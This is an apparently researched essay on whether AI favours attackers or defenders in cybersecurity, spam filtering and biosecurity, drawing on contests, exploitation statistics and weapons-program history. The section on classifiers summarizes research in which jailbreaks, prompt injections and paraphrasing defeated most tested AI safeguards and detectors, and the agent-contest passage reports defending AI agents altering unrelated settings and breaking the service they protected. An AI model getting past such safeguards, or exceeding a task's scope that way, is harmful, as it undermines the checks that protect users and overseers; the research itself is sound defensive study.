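| Numbers | Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Many programs repeat the same flaw, and many organizations depend on the same component |
| Law and organization | Most attacks are illegal, and they risk retaliation | Defenders have to keep their systems running, and they have more bureaucracy |

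A defender's control of its network could matter more as AI improves. The defender can scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws with the largest AI model it can afford. An intruder who did the same on the defender's machines, or copied the software out to scan it elsewhere, would risk discovery. Open-source software lacks this protection because anyone can download it and scan it on their own machines.

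Many defenders don't use the control they have over their own networks. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who headed the NSA's hacking team, saying in 2016 that his people put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed it. He said the NSA knew which technologies were actually there, which could differ from the ones the defenders had intended to use.

Defenders can also limit in advance how much an intruder could destroy, using paper ballots, offline backups and manual controls. AI may weaken these limits. If car makers stop installing steering wheels in self-driving cars, for example, passengers can't take over after an attack.

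Having many attackers and many targets can help either side. When one victim discovers a new kind of attack, security companies can send all their customers a way to recognize it, often automatically. When attackers share their tools on forums, defenders learn from them too. But a flaw in one popular component exposes everyone who uses it.

Defenders have to keep systems running, a burden that attackers mostly don't share. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded airlines, with no attacker involved. If an attacker's tool crashes, it may reveal the attacker, but it doesn't cause this kind of disruption.

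Attackers might still get in even if defenders have much better AI. Lohn imagines a defensive agent that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and an attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If the defender missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. Suppose there are 1.1 million weaknesses and each agent finds a random selection. The defender will miss about 9% of them, so about 91 of the attacker's thousand will remain unfixed. But if the defender's agent finds every weakness the attacker's does, the attacker has no way in.

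Lohn concludes that cyberspace has too many kinds of attackers, targets and goals for a single answer about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research center where he works, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. CSET considers that outcome far from guaranteed.

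### When both sides find more flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. A simplified version of their model has a program with V flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found it and the defender has not, so the expected number of usable flaws is

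V × x × (1 − x)

If a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have an independent probability x of finding any given one, the attacker can expect to find 1.8 flaws that the defender misses when x is 0.1, 5 when x is 0.5, and 0.2 when x is 0.99. Better searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both sides find more, the defender has already fixed a larger share of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land war. Small armies leave gaps in the front that an attacker can exploit, and these gaps close as both armies grow large enough to fill the whole front.

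For human researchers, x has probably been low. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private stockpile of secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of them in a year. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. In this model, his argument holds as long as x is small. AI could raise x past the halfway point, which human researchers had little prospect of doing in large programs.

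Even at x = 0.99 the attacker might still get in, because one usable flaw may be enough. The chance that at least one of the 20 flaws is usable is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)^20, or about 18%, compared with 85% at x = 0.1 and over 99% at x = 0.5.

The model assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a patch, and then every organization that uses the program has to install it. Suppose that an organization has installed only half of the patches when the attack comes. The number of flaws that an attacker can use against it becomes V × x × (1 − x/2). And since a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, they may also learn of every flaw that defenders find. With 20 flaws, the results are:

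| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All patches installed | Half installed | Half installed, and attackers learn from every patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.1 |

An organization that installs only half its patches in time gets little or no benefit when both sides search better. If attackers don't learn from patches, the number of usable flaws keeps rising with x. If they do, the number peaks at about 11 when x is 0.75 and then falls only to about 10.

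New code also brings new flaws. If AI helps a company write ten times as much software at the same flaw density, the number of flaws V rises from 20 to 200. At x = 0.99 the attacker can expect about two usable flaws, slightly more than the 1.8 it could expect when both sides were bad at searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would win decisively only if they found most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

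The two sides may also search with very different budgets. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender 10%, the attacker has about 16 usable flaws out of 20. If the percentages are reversed, the attacker has 0.2 on average. For a popular web browser, the defender's budget includes whatever its maker and outside researchers spend on finding flaws. Attackers may be the only people searching a program that a small company wrote for its own use.

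One departure from the model helps defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, where they find exactly the same ones and the defender patches them first, the attacker has none left to exploit.

A more recent model, in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. While a flaw is unpatched, the number of attackers who target it can multiply. If defenders use AI to speed up patching alone, finding flaws becomes the limit, and the number of attackers can grow faster than defenders find flaws. Defenders therefore have to improve at both.

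### What AI systems did in tests

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how well AI systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A year earlier, systems in the semifinal had found 37% and patched 25%. The systems in the final also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

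Nobody was attacking in this contest, so it can't show which side AI helps more. But the numbers can go into the model. Suppose attackers had equally good tools, and what the two sides found was independent. Out of 20 flaws, the attacker could then expect

20 × 0.77 × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 6

usable ones. If both sides' tools found exactly the same flaws, about three would remain, namely those that the defenders had found but failed to patch. Patching was the weaker skill, even in a contest where nobody had to install anything on a working system.

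The contest in *Cybersecurity AI* did have AI agents on both sides. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. Each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, all of them using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These are the success rates for the 46 teams:

| What counts as success | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: breaking into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
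| Defense: patching at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: patching and keeping the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Defense: patching, keeping the service available and keeping intruders out throughout | 15.2% |

Under the easiest definition of success, defense succeeded nearly twice as often as attack. The differences under stricter definitions were not statistically significant. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and damaged the service they were protecting.

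The differences under the stricter definitions were not significant, but there were too few teams to show that attack and defense were equally hard. The result for the middle definition is compatible with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The defenders also started with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead researchers work for the company that makes the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.

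The contest also shows that an attacker can break in without getting much further. Thirteen teams got into the other machine, but only six of them captured a protected file, and one took full control. The researchers think the 15-minute limit may explain much of this.

Agents have improved quickly since then. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best models can now carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks without human help. The length of cyber tasks they reliably complete has been doubling about every five months.

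### The dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistaken defensive action can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon thinks a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of AI's speed.

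He said company directors may see little difference between an attack that takes down their computers and a botched defense that does the same, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone." In the agent contest, the defenders' success rate fell by more than half once they had to keep the service available, which supports his point that defense can cause outages.

The same article reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This contradicts Chismon less than it might seem to. A software maker can let AI search a copy of its code and can test a patch before releasing it, so a mistake at that stage needn't break anything. The danger he describes arises when an organization changes its own live systems. AI could greatly speed up the writing of patches while barely speeding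 up their installation.

The NCSC does not expect defenders to stay behind forever. It is building an AI system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, describes how AI could bring "game-changing improvements" to defense. The British defense think tank RUSI compares the present to the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm. Attackers adopted those tools, but serious defenders used them to test their own systems. RUSI suggests that the main danger comes before defenders adapt.

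#### Has exploitation risen?

Google's figures show that attackers are exploiting more software flaws, though exploitation is rising less than discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the number of flaws researchers and companies disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025.

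Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that were already public. They did not see a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that Google counted 90 in 2025, below the record of 100. This fits the last column of the table above, where attackers benefit from the flaws that defenders find.

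A case from February shows how quickly attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw. An AI agent working for security researchers discovered a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Some victims lost data.

The security company VulnCheck counts exploited flaws more broadly and found nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports its results:

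- Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI, or 1.3%. That is about the same as the rate for all flaws.
- The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.
- The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.
- The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at around 200, even as publications rose.

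Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concluded that AI was, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. That seems fair, but the 1.3% will probably rise, because many of the flaws had been public for only weeks and half of all exploited flaws take more than 80 days to show up as exploited.

Counts of exploited flaws also don't show how many victims each flaw had. One flaw in a popular product can let attackers into thousands of networks, while a hundred obscure flaws may let them into none. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI's effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown, partly because better detection could explain an apparent increase.

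In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months because, he said, AI can find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

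Horne's forecast is specific enough to check in 2027. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* provides a baseline for comparison. The agency dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about three-quarters of them to hostile states.

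### Organizations that patch late

Faster attacks most endanger organizations that take weeks or months to install a patch. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organizations needed about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Its 2025 study found that, over the year, organizations fully fixed only 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls, and that the median fix took 32 days.

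A rough calculation shows what faster exploitation does to them. If half of the vulnerable systems get a patch every 55 days, the share still unpatched after t days is

0.5^(t/55)

After 120 days, the median time to exploitation in 2025, 22% of systems would still be vulnerable. After 80 days, the median in early 2026, 36% would be. In a case like BeyondTrust's, where six groups attacked within a week, 92% would still be vulnerable. If organizations halved their patching time, the share at 80 days would drop to 13%, lower than the 22% at the 2025 median. The calculation treats all systems alike, but some get a patch on the first day and others never do.

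Organizations delay installing patches partly out of neglect, but also for practical reasons. A hospital can't restart its machines in the middle of an operation, and a factory may have to stop production to install an update. Many organizations also have more patches waiting than their staff can test. The "trailing-edge" organizations that rarely interested attackers in the past may become targets if AI makes small victims worth the effort. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

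Two disasters in 2017 show how much harm the delay can do. In March, Microsoft patched a flaw that the NSA had reportedly known about for years and kept for its own use. After someone leaked the NSA's tools, the WannaCry malware used the flaw in May to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services, and they canceled thousands of appointments. Slayton's warning about governments that stockpile flaws applies here, since secrecy had left those hospitals exposed for years. But the hospitals also had two months to install the patch before the attack.

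The credit agency Equifax also failed to install a patch released that March. Intruders got in about two months later and took the personal data of some 147 million Americans. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims over the breach. Installing the patch would have cost a tiny fraction of that, so defense was not too expensive in this case.

Organizations that patch late can still reduce their losses by preparing to recover. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments to criminals who lock or steal data fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, largely because more victims refused to pay. A victim with good backups has less reason to pay. Ransoms are only part of the damage, because an organization that refuses to pay may still be unable to operate for weeks.

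Software makers can also install patches without leaving the decision to their customers. Web browsers update themselves, and a cloud provider can fix a flaw in its service for every customer at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update spread so widely because it also installed automatically. But if a hospital scanner runs a fifteen-year-old operating system, its maker may no longer write patches for it.

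## Spam filters and other automated classifiers

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case spam and legitimate mail. Like cloud providers, email providers can protect all their customers at once, by changing the filter on their own servers. Spam filtering is one of the clearest successes of defense in computing, but similar classifiers have failed badly at other jobs.

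### Two forecasts about spam

In the early 2000s many people feared that spam would ruin email. In *Save the Mails* (2004), the technology columnist Steve Gillmor wrote that he was avoiding his email program more and more. Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* reported an estimate by Brightmail, which filtered mail for large internet providers, that spam had grown from 58% of email in December 2003 to around 60% a month later.

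Bill Gates, the chairman of Microsoft, made the opposite forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2004: "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* describes the three methods he had in mind. The first would require the sender to solve a puzzle that only a human could solve. The second would require the sender's computer to do a calculation that took trivial computing power for a few messages but a great deal for millions. Gates expected the third to dominate in the long run. People would set a price for email from strangers and collect it only if the message was unwanted. A Microsoft spokesman was more modest, telling Datamation that spam would become "almost an afterthought."

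A year later, even some critics thought Gates was making progress, according to InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*. But when the two years were up, a security executive told CRN, in *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, that anyone could log into their inbox and see that the prediction had failed. A November 2006 blog post, *What happened to the promised spam solution*, complained that spam had become much worse. Spammers were sending it through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and using random text and images to fool filters. None of Gates's three methods became a normal part of sending email.

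According to Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise*, whether Microsoft had kept its promise depended on what "solved" meant. Spam still used enormous amounts of bandwidth and storage, but people with modern filters saw far less of it.

### How a statistical filter works

The programmer Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) described the kind of filter that made this possible. He had first spent six months writing rules by hand. Searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch without losing more real messages, and he thought losing a real message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

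He then tried counting words. His program recorded how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and worked out the probability that a message containing that word was spam. For his own mail, this was 97% for "sex" and 99% for "sexy". If two words have probabilities a and b, a message that contains both is spam with probability

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

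which here gives

(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) ≈ 99.97%

This formula assumes that the words are independent evidence and that spam and legitimate mail are equally common.

The filter also counted words that suggested a message was legitimate. "Describe" and "continuation" appeared in Graham's correspondence but not in his spam, so the filter gave each a spam probability of 1%. If the message above also contained those two words, its probability of being spam would drop to about 25%. The filter would then deliver it, because it stopped only messages above 90%.

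Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. He tested it on his own mail, which contained a lot of programming vocabulary that spammers never used.

The filter could also keep up with spammers. Replacing a letter with a digit to disguise a word made a message easier to catch, since hardly anyone else spelled the word that way. Because each user's filter would learn from that user's mail, a spammer who got past one filter could not be sure of getting past the next. Graham predicted that spammers would have to give up their sales pitches and send bland notes with a link. Few people would respond to such spam, he thought, and "the spammers will actually stop sending it."

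### What email providers added

Spammers responded to filters by writing software that made every message different and by sending more messages. If a filter starts to block 99 messages out of 100, a spammer has to send 100 times as many to reach the same number of people, and botnets made that cheap.

Providers responded by judging the sender as well as the text. Blacklists recorded the addresses of computers that had sent spam. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied a large botnet called Storm and found 81% of its active computers on one such list. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half.

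Users reported the spam that got through, so a few people's complaints about a message could keep it from reaching millions of others. Microsoft also set up more than 100,000 Hotmail accounts solely to attract spam, according to InternetNews.

Email originally let anyone put any address on the "From" line. Authentication standards now let the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail and sign each message digitally. Since February 2024 Google has required authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and it says that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% that year. Spammers can authenticate domains of their own, but doing so ties their messages to a domain that can acquire a bad reputation.

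Other defenders targeted the spammers' infrastructure. In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam volume fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, but within months the spammers had moved elsewhere and it had recovered.

A spammer can rent a new server within minutes, but finding another bank that will process card payments for counterfeit pills takes much longer. For the 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought products advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the advertised goods in the study.

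### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues also measured what spam earned. They infiltrated Storm and changed the links in some of the spam that it was already sending, so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. These are the results for a campaign that advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
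| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

By the one-success argument, the defenders lost 28 times in less than four weeks, once for each sale. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, but hiring someone to send the messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were selling the pills themselves, since hardly anyone else could have made a profit. They saw only about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated that the whole campaign might bring in $3.5 million a year. They also warned against applying their numbers to other kinds of spam.

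The large email providers were already filtering well. Gmail let about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages through to the researchers' test inboxes, Yahoo let through about one in 58,000, and Hotmail let through none. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion, or about $100 for every dollar of spam revenue. Spammers could not have gone on spending much more than they earned, so this looks like offense dominance, but the comparison doesn't show the cost of blocking one more message, which is very low for a large provider. The paper adds that the $20 billion would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology, so filtering was still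 a good investment.

### Spam's share of email

Spam kept growing for years after Gates's forecast. Microsoft later reported that spam made up 97% of all email (Cluley, *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*). The security company Kaspersky has since published lower figures for 2017 (Bisson, 2018) and 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026).

| Period | Spam's share of email | Spam messages per legitimate message |
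|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 (Brightmail) | About 60% | 1.5 |
| Around 2009 (Microsoft) | 97% | 32 |
| 2017 (Kaspersky) | 56% | 1.3 |
| 2025 (Kaspersky) | 45% | 0.8 |

The companies measured different mail in different ways, so only the large changes mean much.

Most of this spam never reaches anyone. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, though outsiders have no good way to check this. If the figure is right, spam makes up about 3% of what reaches the inbox when 97% of incoming mail is spam, and less than 0.1% when 45% is. In 2015 Google gave about the same figure as the lower one for the average Gmail inbox, and said that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder.

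The people who thought spam would ruin email were wrong. Gates was wrong about the date and the methods, though spam did eventually become a minor problem for most users. Graham correctly predicted that filters would work, but spammers did not give up as he expected.

### Fraud that looks like ordinary mail

Graham's method relied on spam being full of sales talk. A message giving a supplier's new bank account number looks like ordinary business, even when it is forged. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook by posing as their hardware supplier and sending them invoices, even though Google ran one of the best spam filters in the world at the time.

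The FBI calls this kind of fraud business email compromise. Victims reported losing about $2.8 billion to it in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025, according to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The 2024 losses averaged about $129,000 across some 21,400 complaints, whereas Storm's customers spent about $100 each. A fraudster therefore has reason to put much more work into each message than a spammer does.

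AI can now do part of that work. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,700 people. Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The software searched the web for information about the owner of each email address and wrote a message to suit that person. Almost three times as many people clicked on these emails as on generic phishing emails. The advantage was about the same whether humans or AI had written the generic emails, so it seems to have come from the personal details rather than better prose.

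Each personalized email cost about three cents, 375 times the price of sending an ordinary spam message in 2008. But if a successful fraud brings in $129,000, the emails pay for themselves when one in 4.3 million succeeds. This calculation leaves out the work of corresponding with the victim and laundering the money, as well as the risk of prison. Those probably matter more to a fraudster than the price of the emails, so cheaper emails need not lead to proportionally more fraud.

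Clicking on a phishing message also does not necessarily lead to a loss. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. The analysis suggests that organizations should measure how many employees give away passwords and how many report the message, as well as how many click.

The evidence on actual losses is thin. The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 such complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 5% of the total in its headline. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of this to investment scams, which leaves $261 million for everything else. Even if all of that had been business email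 compromise, it would be less than 9% of the losses from that crime. The FBI thinks its count may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the email that fooled them.

Phishing has not become much more common, either. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group, counts 3.8 million attacks in 2025, up from 3.76 million in 2024. This may be an undercount, because some email systems now stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to the group.

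Security companies disagree widely about how much damage phishing does. Kaspersky says that one in ten attacks on businesses starts with phishing and that AI has made the threat significantly worse. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda Networks estimate that links personalized phishing alone to 66% of data breaches. The distinction between attacks and breaches hardly explains such a large difference, and both companies sell email protection.

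By the end of 2025, AI had made targeted phishing cheaper and more persuasive in experiments, but loss figures did not yet show a surge attributable to AI. Targeted fraud already cost billions of dollars a year before AI could write a convincing email, and filters had not contained it.

### Classifiers against adaptive attackers

Classifiers do much worse against adaptive attackers, who study a particular defense and tailor their attack to it. Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to see, can make a classifier mislabel it. They call such inputs adversarial examples. Many defenses against them seemed to work when published but failed soon afterwards.

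In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partially. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues, including Carlini, defeated thirteen more defenses. Most of the designers had tried to test their defenses against adaptive attacks.

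The record for language models is similar. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its makers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on another person's behalf. Most of the defenses' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Four of the defenses were separate filters that tried to spot malicious text, and the best let 71% of the attacks through. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who found a way past the defense in every scenario.

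Together, these four studies examined 44 defenses and at least partially defeated 42 of them. Carlini worked on all four, so the results measure how defenses hold up against some of the most skilled attackers in the field. The researchers also chose which defenses to attack.

The studies support the claim that some attack will eventually succeed, but they don't establish offense dominance in the strict sense. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and say they were not studying how hard each defense was to break. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

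A filter can make attacks considerably harder without being unbreakable. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a pair of classifiers that screened users' prompts and its model's responses. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the test within a week.

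### Detecting AI-written text and fake media

Early detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, by its own account, recognized 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through it, and AI wrote 200 of them. The detector flags 52 of the AI essays and 72 of the human ones, so humans wrote most of the essays it flags. OpenAI withdrew it after six months because of its low accuracy. A study that year found that several popular detectors flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written.

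The best detectors have improved a great deal. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few errors of either kind on medium-length or longer passages. That result applies to the models and disguises they tried. A writer can keep rewording a text until the detector passes it. In a 2023 experiment, automatic paraphrasing cut one detector's success rate from 70% to 5%.

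Fake pictures, audio and video are at least as hard to detect outside the laboratory. The benchmark Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains fakes that circulated on social media and elsewhere online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored 45–50% lower on it, by a standard measure, than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

An alternative is to authenticate what is genuine, as email providers do. Gmail can reject bulk mail that lacks authentication because honest companies have had years to adopt it. Some cameras now sign their pictures digitally, and some AI companies put hidden marks in what their models generate. But nearly all genuine photographs are still unsigned, so nobody can treat an unsigned photograph as fake yet.

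### Why spam filters did better

All these classifiers learn statistical patterns from examples, so the technology alone can't explain why filters contained spam while adaptive attackers keep beating other classifiers. One difference is how much harm a single miss does. Deleting a spam message takes about a second, but one fraudulent invoice can cost a company its year's profit, and someone who finds a working jailbreak can share it with thousands of others.

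Attackers' profits also differ. Each spam message costs almost nothing to send but also earns almost nothing, so a filter that blocks nine-tenths of what used to get through can turn a profitable campaign into a losing one. Spammers also lose something when they fail, because a hijacked computer loses much of its value once it is blacklisted. By contrast, a student who pastes an essay into a free detector and rewords the parts it flags loses nothing if an attempt fails.

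Spammers also get poor feedback. Storm's computers counted a message as delivered once the mail server accepted it, but Gmail accepted much of Storm's spam and then filed it as junk. Gmail, meanwhile, was learning from its users which messages were spam. Spammers can get some of the missing feedback by opening test accounts. But someone attacking a chatbot sees immediately whether an attempt has worked, and in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated attacker also received the detectors' confidence scores.

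A spam filter is one of several obstacles. A spammer also needs computers that are not on a blacklist, a domain with a decent reputation and a bank. Organizations can put similar obstacles in the way of targeted fraud, and some of these don't require anyone to recognize a fake. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated. Calling the real officer on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was. Google began requiring its employees to log in with physical security keys in 2017. The keys do not work on a fake login page, so a password stolen there is of little use by itself. A year later the company said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the requirement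 began.

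## Disease, biological weapons and public health defenses

A contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Meanwhile, defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to most of the population. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that attackers have significant advantages in biology because a pathogen can do its damage before countermeasures are ready. Many people who write about AI agree, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" (quoted in *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*).

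### Four asymmetries against one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study for the view that offense currently has the advantage in biology. Casey Aveggio and three colleagues published it at RAND in 2025 under the title *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes the five differences between attackers and defenders that they describe:

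- Speed. Pathogens multiply exponentially after a release, while vaccines need discovery, testing, approval and distribution.
- Cost. Turner's illustration is that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while billions of vaccine doses cost billions.
- Number of threats. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans. An attacker can pick one, but defenders have to prepare for them all.
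- Tolerance for failure. This is the one-success argument, applied to disease.
- Access to tools and knowledge. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open science, while attackers have to work in secret.

Only the last of these differences favors defenders. But the study describes the differences without measuring them, so the defenders' one advantage could outweigh the attackers' four. The study also doesn't compare the costs of offense and defense, which it would need to do to establish offense dominance.

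The cost argument has the same weakness as the one about the world's cybersecurity budget. It compares the price of making one pathogen with the price of protecting everybody from every disease. Governments would pay for most of the vaccines and hospitals in that total anyway, because of natural disease. The comparison also leaves out what attackers spend on failed attempts, and nearly all the attempts in the historical record failed.

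### What weapons programs achieved

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons program in history. It signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons and then secretly expanded the program, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. The program lasted into the early 1990s, and there is no confirmed case of the Soviet military using biological weapons in a war. The best-documented victims were at least 66 Soviet citizens killed by a leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

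*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, found that a militarily useful weapon required skills that existed only in the accumulated experience of the site's workers, and was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure." Researchers call such skills tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down.

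Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest argument that such knowledge is the main barrier, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and her later book of the same name. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the archives of several programs. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling, so a team that follows written instructions can still fail without knowing why. Organization mattered as well, because skills spread only when scientists work closely together and talk freely. Secret programs suffer most because secrecy keeps their own people from learning from one another.

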